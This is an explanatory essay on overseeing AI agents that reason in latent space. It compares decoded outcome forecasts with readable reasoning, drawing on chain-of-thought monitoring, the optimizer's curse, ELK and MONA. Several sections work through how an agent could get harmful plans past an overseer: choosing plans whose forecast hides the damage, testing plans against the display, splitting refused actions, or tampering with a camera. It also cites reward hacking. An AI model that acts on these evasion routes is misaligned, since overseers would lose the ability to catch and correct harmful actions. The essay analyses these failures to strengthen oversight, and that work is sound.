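# Overseeing AI agents that reason in latent space by reading their predicted outcomes or their reasoning

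## The two things an overseer might read in a planning agent

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as moving a robot arm, filling in web forms or maintaining a company's servers. To oversee an agent, a person (or another program working for that person) inspects what it is about to do and stops it if necessary. Inspecting the action alone is often not enough, because a one-line command can have effects that are not clear from its text. Some agents predict what will happen if they carry out a plan, and an overseer may be able to read the prediction. Some also leave a record of their reasoning, from which an overseer may learn how the agent arrived at the plan.

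Language-model agents have so far done most of their long reasoning in ordinary text, but researchers have now built models that do part of it in latent space, the vectors of numbers inside a neural network. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, contrasts text, which people can read and check, with vectors whose individual dimensions have no straightforward meaning for a human reader. An agent that reasons in latent space might still give readable predictions while the reasoning that picked its plan stays hidden. How much oversight those predictions preserve depends first on how such agents choose their plans.

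### How a planning agent chooses

The simplest agent does not plan. It has a policy, a function from the agent's current picture of its situation to an action. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) writes this as *a* = π(*z*), where *z* is the agent's internal state, π the policy and *a* the action. The policy does not have to represent what the action will lead to. Because training has favoured actions that brought reward, the policy may be very good and still contain no forecast for an overseer to read.

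A model-based agent adds a world model, the part that predicts what will follow from an action. At each decision the agent proposes several candidate plans, and for each one the world model predicts a rollout, a sequence of future states. A scoring function turns each rollout into a number. The agent executes the plan with the highest number, or more often only its first action, then looks at the result and plans again. For single actions the rule is

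*a*\* = argmax over *a* of score(sim(*o*, *a*)),

where *o* is what the agent currently observes and sim is the world model. Search is the name for the whole business of generating, scoring and selecting candidates.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a web agent that runs this loop in plain language. In one example, the agent has three candidate actions: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. The language model GPT-4o writes a short description of what each action would bring about and predicts a further step from there. It then grades each predicted sequence as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent averages the grades over several simulations. "Electronics" has the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicks it. The agent simulates actions because many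 actions on websites, such as submitting an order, can't be undone, which makes it dangerous to try the alternatives for real. On 100 tasks on live websites, WebDreamer succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 26% for a reactive agent that chose actions without simulating them.

Look-ahead does not always help much. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes the same kind of loop for agents that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard, with a judge model choosing among the predicted screens. It reports that the loop added little once the agents had tutorials to follow. Developers of such agents therefore have less reason to build in a forecast, even if an overseer could use it. Agents can also use forecasts at different stages. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work in text, separates simulators, whose predictions drive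 the choice of action, from verifiers, which screen or rewrite an action the agent has already proposed. A verifier's forecast may stop a bad action, but it does not show the overseer why the agent proposed it.

The loop can predict and score outcomes as vectors, without words or pictures. The robot planner in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) turns the current camera image and an image of the goal into two vectors. For each candidate sequence of actions, it predicts a series of further vectors and scores the sequence by the distance between the last of these and the goal vector. The planner samples many sequences, keeps the best, samples again around those, and repeats. An engineer can print every candidate and its distance, but can't tell from the distances what the robot would knock over on the way.

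MuZero, a game-playing system that Murphy describes, trains its world model to predict the immediate reward, the expected future reward and the best move, but never the next image of the board or screen. Murphy justifies such designs on the engineering grounds that observations like images are hard to predict and full of irrelevant detail, and that an agent can behave optimally without predicting them. So designers aiming only for performance need not build agents whose forecasts people can read.

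What Murphy calls background planning, in which the rollouts take place during training, can also mislead an overseer. Dreamer, the best-known system of this type, trains a policy on imagined futures, and the policy then acts without simulating anything. An overseer could still run the world model to forecast the outcome of Dreamer's next action, but that forecast would have played no part in choosing the action.

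### Chain of thought and the case for monitoring it

Most language-model agents instead give overseers a chain of thought to read, which is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer or action. Developers train reasoning models to write a lot of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by Korbak, Balesni and a large group of colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argues that this text gives overseers an unusual opportunity. The paper proposes that an automated monitor read the chain of thought and flag signs of an intent to misbehave.

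The argument starts from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. Each time the model produces a token (a word or piece of a word), information moves up through a fixed stack of layers. The top layers' results can return to the bottom only as a written token, which the model reads when it produces the next one. A chain of reasoning with more consecutive steps than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the text somewhere. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They add that models often reason in text even when they don't need to, a propensity that is less dependable than a necessity, and that models trained on human writing tend to use words as people do. Models caught cheating on tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

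In the same paper, Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. Heavier reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result may let the text drift away from legible English. If developers grade the chain of thought directly, the model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. Optimizing the final answer can affect the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. New architectures might make written reasoning unnecessary. They concede that even today a model can write harmless-looking text while the incriminating reasoning stays in its activations, and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. They recommend monitoring as one layer of safety among several, and ask developers to weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting a new architecture.

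I the necessity argument is the strongest part of this case, it is also the part that an architectural change can remove.

### Two routes to latent reasoning

A model discards information when it writes a token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, explains that the model first computes a hidden state, a single vector from its last layer, and then reduces it to one token. The vector may represent several plausible next steps, or doubt about which is right, but the token shows only the step that was chosen.

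*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without converting its hidden state into a word at each step. Coconut feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input, where a word's embedding would normally go. Training starts with written reasoning and, in stages, replaces the first step, then the first two, and so on with these "continuous thoughts". On logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of relations, a small model (GPT-2) became more accurate as more of its steps became latent. Hao and colleagues found that one continuous thought can hold several possible next steps, so the model explores them in parallel and drops the bad ones later.

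The training objective rewards a continuous thought for helping to predict the text that follows, not for preserving the sentence it replaced, so there may be no sentence for an overseer to recover. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) attributes both the gain in efficiency and the safety concern to the fact that continuous thoughts have no inherent interpretation as text.

The other route keeps the sequence of tokens and adds computation before each one. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of 3.5 billion parameters with two opening layers, a core of four and two closing layers. The user can choose how many times the model runs its core. With 32 passes, the eight layers amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation before each token.

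Raschka, a machine-learning writer, points out in discussing unconfirmed reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses loops that a looped model can still write out its reasoning, with extra computation behind each word. But looping makes written steps necessary for fewer tasks, because a deeper stack can hold a longer chain of reasoning. Coconut removes the written steps entirely while the model is in latent mode.

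### Outcome-level and process-level transparency

An agent has outcome-level transparency when an overseer can read what the agent predicts will happen if it carries out a plan. It has process-level transparency when an overseer can read how the agent found the plan and why it preferred that plan to the alternatives. WebDreamer's descriptions of future web pages are an example of the first kind, and a chain of thought is mostly an example of the second, though it may also include predictions.

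The idea of understanding agents by reading their predicted outcomes predates latent reasoning in language models. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) proposed that an agent justify an action by comparing its expected consequences with those of an alternative the user has in mind, on the grounds that non-experts care mostly about consequences. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) recovered the chain of events that a trained agent expected to follow from its action, such as taking another card in blackjack. This method mathematically guarantees that the recovered expectations agree with the values the agent uses to rank its actions, a guarantee that is missing when a decoder prints a sentence beside a plan.

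*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between variable and algorithmic transparency. Variable transparency is whether people can understand the intermediate states of a computation, and algorithmic transparency is whether they can use those states to reconstruct the process that led to the output. This distinction does not match the one between predicted outcomes and reasoning one to one.

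Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a given piece of information in a network's activations, shows that an agent has identified the largest folder on a server. Reading this intermediate state increases variable transparency, but it doesn't give the overseer a forecast, because the information is about the present and doesn't show what the agent will do about the folder. Conversely, a decoder may turn the last vector of a rollout into a clear sentence about the future while every earlier vector remains unreadable. The overseer then has a forecast but very little variable transparency.

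Algorithmic transparency and process-level transparency also differ. The robot planner's search is a short, published procedure, and an engineer can replay each round of sampling exactly, so the outer loop has a fair amount of algorithmic transparency. But the replay doesn't show why a predicted future came out close to the goal, and process-level transparency requires knowing why the planner preferred that future.

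### An agent told to free disk space

For example, a company might tell an agent to free disk space on a server that is almost full. The agent has a latent world model, and a decoder (a network that turns a latent state into something people can read) prints one line for each predicted result. The agent computes its scores from the latent vectors, not from the printed lines.

| Plan | Decoded forecast | Latent score |
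|---|---|---|
| A. Compress old application logs | "22% free, all services running" | 0.58 |
| B. Move old backups to another server | "31% free, all services running, backups slower to restore" | 0.71 |
| C. Run the clean-up script in deep mode | "40% free, all services running" | 0.93 |

Plan C wins. Every word of its forecast is accurate, but the forecast omits that deep mode also deletes the audit logs, which record who did what on the server and which the company has to keep. Those logs account for almost none of the space gained.

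Real forecasts have gaps of this kind for ordinary reasons. WebDreamer prompts its model for a concise description of an action's effects. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) presents a system for office software that predicts a text description of the "agent-relevant" changes, then uses it to generate the next screenshot. If a file disappears from a folder that isn't open, the screenshot won't show the change, and the text will mention it only if the model has learned to treat it as relevant. *MemWM* (2026) tries to measure the problem by scoring whether predicted states preserve the facts that are critical to behaviour. That score depends on which facts count as critical, and a list of facts relevant to freeing disk space could easily omit the audit logs.

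An overseer who can read only the outcomes sees the middle column of the table and will probably approve plan C. Checking the forecast against the server afterwards would not help, since 40% of the disk is free and every service is running, as predicted. A careful overseer might wonder where the extra space came from, but the forecast does not show this. The overseer also cannot tell whether the world model failed to predict the loss of the logs, which would call for a better world model, or predicted it in a vector that the decoder rendered incompletely, which would call for a better decoder.

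If the overseer instead sees the reasoning but not the forecasts, the text might say, "Deep mode empties the whole log directory, including the audit trail. No service reads it. Choose deep mode." The overseer can stop the plan on that basis, but has to work out the consequences alone and may miss any that the reasoning doesn't mention, such as plan B slowing the recovery of backups.

An overseer who can read both the reasoning and the forecast can compare them. If the reasoning mentions the audit trail and the forecast does not, the mismatch is itself a warning. Both can still fail if neither mentions the logs. Without either text, the overseer has only the name of a script and the number 0.93, and doesn't learn about the logs until an auditor asks for them.

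Access to the process can also show whether the agent wanted the logs deleted, perhaps to hide something it did earlier, or was indifferent to their deletion. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test: an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. To apply it, an overseer would have the agent rescore plan B as if B were also certain to delete the audit logs. If B's score stays at 0.71, the deletion was a side effect of plan C. If it rises to 0.93, plan C won because of the deletion. The decoded forecast for plan C is the same in both cases. The test requires access to how the agent scores altered plans, which outcome-level transparency does not provide.

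### Where existing systems fall

Four systems from the literature illustrate the four combinations.

| | Search or reasoning readable | Search or reasoning not readable |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted outcomes readable** | WebDreamer | PlaNet |
| **No readable predicted outcomes** | Gemma 4, acting without look-ahead | MuZero |

WebDreamer writes its candidates, forecasts and grades as text, though an overseer can read the reasons behind a grade only as far as the grading model writes them out. PlaNet, the forerunner of Dreamer, plans when it has to choose an action, using a world model trained to fit observations. Its decoder can therefore show a predicted future as an image, although the scoring uses vectors. Gemma 4 is an ordinary language model from Google DeepMind that writes a chain of thought. If a developer has it act directly, it may mention consequences along the way, but it doesn't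 have to predict them. MuZero searches over vectors that its training never tied to anything visible.

These places can change because they depend partly on which decoder the overseer has. Without its image decoder, PlaNet would move down beside MuZero. The robot planner that scores by distance is also beside MuZero, but would move up if someone trained a working decoder on its vectors. Variable transparency shifts in the same way. Engels and colleagues rate the same model as either far more opaque than its conventional counterpart or barely more opaque, depending on whether they count its intermediate states as readable. However, a decoder added later can recover only what the vectors contain. If the loss of the audit logs changes neither the reward nor the best next action, training a world model like MuZero's doesn't push it to represent that loss, and no decoder will find it in the vectors.

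## Theoretical arguments on whether checking a predicted outcome is enough

The simplest argument for relying on readable predictions is that a plan's consequences do not depend on how the agent found it. An overseer with a test that every bad plan fails would not need to read the agent's reasoning, whether the agent found the plan by careful thought, by luck or while looking for a way to do damage.

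In mathematics, checking the outcome can be enough, because a computer can check a proof regardless of how it was found. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Nobody had to know which ideas Claude tried first or why it dropped them. If Claude had been looking for a false proof that looked right, the checker would still have rejected the bad step. *Towards Guaranteed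 Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that this works because finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so people need to understand only that code.

A plan for a server or a robot is harder to check than a proof because its effects lie outside the file, so the checker needs a model of the world, which may be wrong. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated exactly in a few lines, although people still have to confirm that those lines match what Riemann meant. Nobody has an exact statement of "no serious harm". A proof also remains valid, whereas a plan's effects continue after the period the forecast covers.

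### Tool AI and the step that displays the answer

Karnofsky (2012), reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, used Google Maps as a model for a safe planner. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticizing the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, for overlooking what he called tool AI. Google Maps scores many routes and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to take it. A tool in this sense calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed body of data, and then summarizes the calculation. The summary gives the action, what it would probably lead to along the way, and other actions that scored well. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Because a tool isn't instructed to maximize anything through what it displays, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the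 display to be deceptive. He thought a tool might rank the options badly but would not mislead the user on purpose.

Karnofsky's summary included other actions that scored well, and he expected users to see the tool's reasoning as well as its predictions. Tool AI was therefore meant to provide both outcome-level and process-level transparency. A latent planner with a decoder shows users only its predictions and, unlike tool AI, also acts.

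Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that the display was the hard part. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the accurate answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people cannot confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Designers might reward plans that users can understand, but then the search would optimize the explanation too. A planner that scores only the end result might tell the user something false because acting on it leads to that result. Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that the danger appears when someone tries to express it mathematically.

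Karnofsky is right about software like Google Maps, which does not select what it displays for its effect on the driver. Yudkowsky's worry applies to systems whose output is selected for its effect on the reader, and ordinary training can produce such systems. If developers reward an agent whenever a reviewer approves its plan, training favours whatever wording of the forecast gets approval. Karnofsky's argument therefore holds only if the decoder is not trained on that reward.

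### Guardrails inside the planner

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed putting the check inside the agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a planning loop in which a cost module turns each predicted state into a single number for "discomfort". One part of the cost is hard-wired, so training cannot alter it, and it covers things like damage to the agent and violations of fixed behavioural constraints. A trainable part, the critic, estimates the future hard-wired cost.

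In lecture slides from two years later, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, separates the task from the guardrails and applies the guardrails to the whole predicted trajectory. In symbols, the agent looks for the actions *a*₀, *a*₁, … that minimize

*C*(*s*ₜ at the end) + the sum of *G*(*s*ₜ) over every step,

where *s*ₜ is the predicted state after step *t*, *C* measures the distance from the goal and *G* is the guardrail cost. A plan that reaches its goal by way of a dangerous state pays for that state. LeCun also allows for several possible futures per plan, so that the agent can plan for the worst of them.

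A hidden search looks tolerable under this design because every plan has to pass *G*. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a blog post, argues that an overseer who could decode the predicted states could refuse to run any plan that includes a catastrophic state. The post concedes that a powerful enough agent could learn to model this check and avoid it. It also warns that if developers train the modules together, the world model may start to learn a policy of its own instead of only predicting outcomes.

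*G* is part of what the search minimizes, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it unless the designer makes the guardrail an absolute limit. If *G* mistakenly assigns a low cost to a dangerous state, the search can also favor plans that lead there. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of a network trained on human-labelled video frames to score how happy nearby humans are. The developers freeze the network and build it into the cost module. While using a video editor, the agent finds that certain textures on the screen produce extraordinarily high happiness scores, and makes more of them. Freezing the network stops the agent from rewriting its guardrail but leaves the guardrail's mistakes in place. Byrnes finds the same weakness in the critic, since an agent that considers very unusual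 plans will find ones to which the critic wrongly assigns low costs.

### A separate model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which places the check outside the agent. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The approach needs a world model because people care about outcomes, and without one a verifier can establish only facts about inputs and outputs, such as "never prints this command". The guarantee holds however developers made the AI and, in the paper's words, "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable".

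Dalrymple and colleagues' argument is the strongest published version of the claim that an overseer can ignore the search, but a decoded forecast does not meet its conditions. They grade the world model, the safety specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. The agent's own latent world model would count as a "trained black-box world simulator", which is level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. A person who reads the forecast and decides whether it sounds acceptable is a level 1 specification on a scale from 0 to 7. For verification, the overseer has at best some ad hoc testing, which is level 1 on a scale where strong guarantees start at level 8. The world model must also cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where effects are uncertain, include too many rather than too few. A decoder that prints one line per plan meets neither requirement.

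Critics of the approach say that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the most worrying AI systems are the ones that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if such systems are possible then so are accurate world models. This is reasonable, but the accurate model might be the one inside the agent, in vectors that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to give up some accuracy to stay interpretable. They suggest specifying a set of things people might do and having the verifier check the plan against all of them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models with a measurable error and a symbolic layer on which a verifier can work, which would partly address the problem of unreadable models. It presents this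 as a vision, supported by early results on separate pieces.

Even an audited model's errors accumulate over a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. But ε must hold for the plans the agent actually chooses. Engineers usually measure errors on ordinary plans, and a search does not choose plans at random, so the measured rate may not apply. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues more generally that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can enter anywhere from the first observation to the updates that follow an action.

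### Choosing the best forecast also chooses errors

An agent that picks the plan with the best predicted result tends to pick a plan whose prediction is too optimistic. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on business decisions. Ben-Haim (2019) works through their argument in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose that an agent compares *N* plans and all of them are in fact equally good. The world model estimates the value of each with an error. The errors are independent, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with spread *s*, and average zero, so the model is not biased towards optimism. Because the plans are equal, the one with the highest estimate is simply the one with the largest error. The probability that a single error is below *x* times *s* is Φ(*x*), which anyone can look up in a table of the normal distribution. The probability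 that all *N* are below it is Φ(*x*) multiplied by itself *N* times, or Φ(*x*)ᴺ, and this gives the distribution of the winner's error. With ten plans, Φ(*x*)¹⁰ reaches one half at *x* = 1.50, so half the time the winner is overrated by more than 1.5*s*. The average comes from the integral

∫ *x* · *N* · Φ(*x*)ᴺ⁻¹ · φ(*x*) d*x*,

where φ is the bell curve itself. It is 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If forecasts of free disk space are typically off by four percentage points, then the best of 1,000 equally good clean-up plans will on average promise about 13 points too much.

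The plans need not be equal for the bias to appear. Write *V* for an estimate and *v* for a true value, and compare the chosen plan with the plan that is really best. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best plan's true value. So

*V*(chosen) − *v*(chosen) ≥ *V*(best) − *v*(best).

The right-hand side averages zero because the errors don't affect which plan is really best. The left-hand side, which is how much the chosen plan is overrated, therefore averages zero or more.

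A better decoder does not help. If the vectors encode a prediction of 40% free space and the actual figure will be 27%, a perfect decoder still prints "40% free". The overseer reads the estimate that ranked highest, including the error that helped it rank there.

The size of the effect depends on the plans, and it is largest when they are equally good, because only error separates them. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recalculated the effect for three options whose true values are one *s* apart. The average overrating is 0.54*s*, compared with 0.85*s* for equal options. The original 2006 paper had given 0.22*s* because of a mistake in the simulation. At two *s* apart, the average overrating is 0.21*s*, so the curse fades as the options become more distinct, but much more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. Shared errors also weaken it. If a planner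 misjudges the size of the whole disk, every forecast shifts together and the ranking stays the same. The harmful errors are those specific to one plan, and unusual plans probably have more of them.

There is a standard remedy, which is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If true values vary around an average *m* with spread *t*, the corrected estimate is

*m* + (*V* − *m*) × *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

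When *t* and *s* are equal, the correction halves the distance from the average. It can also change which option looks best. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the remedy, describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is marked 50, and its label is almost exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by nearly 20, and the highest is marked 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so the sensible choice is the box marked 50. An overseer can make this correction without seeing the search, but needs to know *m*, *t* and *s*. Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get these distributions, which is harder to answer when an agent has invented a kind of plan that nobody has tried.

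On its own, the curse means only that chosen plans tend to turn out worse than predicted. It becomes a safety problem when the score includes safety, as it does in LeCun's design, because the agent will then tend to choose plans whose risks the model has underestimated.

### The same display with different searches behind it

The optimizer's curse assumes that the only goal of the search is a good result. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose that 10% of plans are bad, 1% of bad plans decode as good, and all good plans pass. Out of 100,000 plans, 90,000 are good and pass, 9,900 are bad and fail, and 100 are bad and pass.

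If the search doesn't favor or avoid bad plans, a plan that passes the check and is approved has about a 0.1% chance of being bad (100 of the 90,100 plans that pass), however many plans the agent examined. Suppose instead that the search ranks bad plans that pass above all others. Each candidate has a 0.001 probability of being such a plan, so the chance of finding at least one among *N* candidates is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 1% for 10 candidates and 63% for 1,000.

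In an intermediate case, the agent prefers bad plans but cannot tell which ones will decode as good. It then submits a bad plan whenever it finds one, and the display shows 99 in 100 of these plans to be bad. The table gives the chance that the overseer approves a bad plan if the overseer shuts the agent down after a single rejection.

| Candidates examined | Indifferent to badness | Prefers bad plans, cannot test them on the display | Prefers bad plans, can test them |
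|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.65% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

The display misses one bad plan in a hundred, and the overseer reads a forecast that sounds fine before approving. The display is identical in every column, so the overseer can't tell from it which column applies.

The proviso about shutting the agent down matters a great deal, because an agent that cannot test its plans in advance can test them by submitting them. If the overseer merely asks for another plan after each rejection, 100 submissions of bad plans give the agent a 63% chance of getting one through. Those rejections would at least alert the overseer. An agent that tests its plans internally gives no such warning, because it submits only one plan, which passes.

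An agent can prefer bad plans without malice. Some harmful shortcuts, such as skipping a slow safety step, also raise the score, and an agent that simply maximizes its score will take one if it happens to decode as good. The agent doesn't need a copy of the decoder to test plans, because training that rewards approval can teach it which predicted states decode as good. The 63% figure assumes that the search tries plans at random, so it is not an upper limit. The methods LeCun lists for his planner include gradient-based ones, which move step by step towards whatever scores best and could find a rare plan much sooner.

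Even a slight suspicion that the search is hostile raises the risk of approving a plan. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the search is hostile and examines 1,000 candidates, and a 99% chance that it is indifferent. The risk is then about 0.7%, nearly seven times the risk when the search is known to be indifferent, and most of it comes from the 1% chance of a hostile search. To reduce the risk from a hostile search of that size to 0.1%, the display could miss only one bad plan in 100,000. Lean's checker is the limiting case. If it misses nothing, the third column is zero for any *N*, whatever Claude was looking for.

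### The diamond that stays on camera

The decoded forecasts so far have been wrong, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which the forecast is correct and the overseer is still fooled. An AI protects a diamond by operating a vault with many sensors and mechanical devices. A predictor takes the current video and a proposed sequence of operations and predicts what the camera will show. A planner then searches for operations after which the predicted video still shows the diamond.

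Some of those operations keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. In both cases, the predicted image and the later recording show a diamond, so comparing them doesn't reveal the theft. But the predictor has to represent the screen to predict the picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues say that it "knows" about the tampering, and the problem is how to get it to report what it knows. According to *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, which summarizes the example, the overseer would want to ask the predictor whether it expects a screen in front of the camera.

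One could train a second network to answer such questions from the predictor's internal state. People would have to supply the training answers, and they can answer correctly only for situations they understand. Christiano and colleagues point out that two quite different networks would fit those examples equally well. One would report what the predictor has computed, while the other would predict what a person watching the video would believe and report that. Their answers would differ only when the video misleads people. In those cases the overseer needs the correct answer, but people can't provide it as a training label. A decoder that turns latent forecasts into sentences has the same problem if it was trained on people's descriptions of outcomes.

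The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which released the report, offered prizes for solutions. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC described the problem as unsolved in the worst case because, for every training method it had considered, it could describe a situation in which the network gives bad answers despite having the information to give good ones. ARC said such situations may or may not come up in practice. Good results on ordinary cases therefore cannot rule out a decoder of the wrong kind, and experiments are needed to find out how often training produces one.

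Here, too, search makes the failure likely. Without a search for plans that end with a diamond on the screen, a plan that displays a fake picture would be a rare accident. A planner that examines enough operations will find such a plan, and will rate it highly if protecting the real diamond is difficult.

### What a true and complete forecast leaves out

Even if the decoder is perfect and the world model is right about everything, a plan's predicted outcome doesn't show which alternatives the agent rejected. Suppose an agent that handles a company's purchasing predicts that switching to a certain supplier will cut costs by 8% without delays, and lists every other effect of the switch. The overseer would not learn from this that the agent rejected another supplier that would have cut costs by 12%. Approving the plan would be safe but wasteful, and if the agent rejects the better supplier every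 time, that may be a sign of a more serious problem.

The forecast does not give the agent's motive, either. The agent may have chosen the supplier for the price, or because training made it prefer companies whose ordering systems accept its requests without a human signature. A defender of outcome checks can reply that the motive makes no difference to this purchase, which is right if the check is perfect. But if the check misses one bad plan in a hundred, the motive determines which column of the table applies.

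Knowing an agent's motive also helps predict what it will do next. A forecast covers one plan in one situation, and two agents that submit the same plan today may behave differently when the budget is tight or when nobody is reviewing. Overseers can avoid having to extrapolate by checking every plan, provided that they have the resources to do so and that each plan's effects are separate from the next one's. However, an agent could split a purchase that the overseer would refuse into ten small ones, each submitted as its own plan with a harmless forecast. LeCun's guardrails, which add up penalties along a whole trajectory, would catch this within a single plan but not across ten. An overseer who could read the reasoning might see at the first purchase that it was part of a larger scheme.

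*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that an AI can make questions about the world easier to answer by simplifying or controlling the world. A record of accurate forecasts is therefore less reassuring than it seems. For example, the purchasing agent could keep its cost forecasts accurate by tying the company to long fixed-price contracts, which would take away the company's freedom to change its mind.

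### Replies that do not require reading the search

The overseer could instead use a forecast from a different world model, which deals well with the optimizer's curse. The agent's search favors plans that its own model overrates, so if the second model's errors are unrelated to the first's, its forecast is right on average, however many plans the agent examined. If the errors are partly correlated, part of the bias remains. With normal errors of equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, half the bias remains, so the best of 1,000 plans would still look 1.6*s* too good. Two models trained on the same data may well have errors this correlated.

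Independence also helps against a hostile search. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in *n* cases, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in *n*². If the overseer of the 1,000-candidate search has a second, independent display that also misses one bad plan in a hundred, the chance that the agent finds a bad plan that passes both falls from 63% to 1%, even if the agent can test its plans on both displays. But if the second display catches only half of the bad plans that got past the first, the chance is still 39%, and if both displays predict only what the vault's camera will show, the second adds nothing. The reply holds even when the search is unreadable, provided that someone has measured the displays' independence on the kind of plans a search would find, rather than on average plans.

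Limiting the search is simpler. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10 cuts the hostile case from 63% to 1%, but the plans are worse. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related idea, which is to use only safety specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, so that nothing is left to optimize once it does. If a planner has an explicit outer loop, an engineer can enforce a cap by counting the candidates. Latent reasoning makes this much harder. One of Coconut's continuous thoughts can hold several possible next steps at once, so an engineer who limits the number of thoughts still doesn't know how many alternatives the model weighed. Training is also a search. If developers reward approved plans over a million training episodes, the resulting agent has been selected over those episodes for producing plans that get approved, even if it considers only one plan when it acts.

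*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) recommends avoiding this situation by building AI systems out of steps that people can understand and supervising those steps directly, instead of training a system end to end on its final results. A research assistant built this way might have separate steps for finding papers, judging each one and combining the judgements, and a reviewer could inspect what every step produced. The approach has little to offer once an agent does its whole search in latent space, because there is no readable intermediate work to inspect. Developers can still apply it in part by cutting a long task into short stages and requiring readable output between them. Each stage may still hide a small search, but any plan that needs several stages must pass through the text between them, where a reviewer can read it unless the agent hides it in the wording.

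MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) comes closest to a method that works on a search nobody can read. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn a first step whose only use is to set up a later trick. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward. Part of that reward is an overseer's judgement, made before the results are in, of how useful the step will be for the future, which is meant to keep the agent from becoming short-sighted. A step that helps only through a trick the overseer does not foresee gets no extra reward. In one of their test environments, an agent moves boxes on a grid while a camera watches, and it can gain reward by blocking the camera with a box. The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary reinforcement learning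 but not under MONA.

MONA doesn't require anyone to read the agent's reasoning, because it removes the training incentive for the trick instead of detecting the result. It does require small steps. If a single step contains a long latent search, the agent can fit the whole trick inside that step and earn approval for a proposal whose danger the overseer has failed to notice. MONA also governs only what training rewards, so an agent with a MONA-trained policy and a separate world model could still search many steps ahead when it acts, and the table would apply to that search as before. Finally, the overseer's approval is a prediction about consequences, so MONA relies on the overseer being able to tell a good step from a bad one. In the vault, that would mean noticing the screen.

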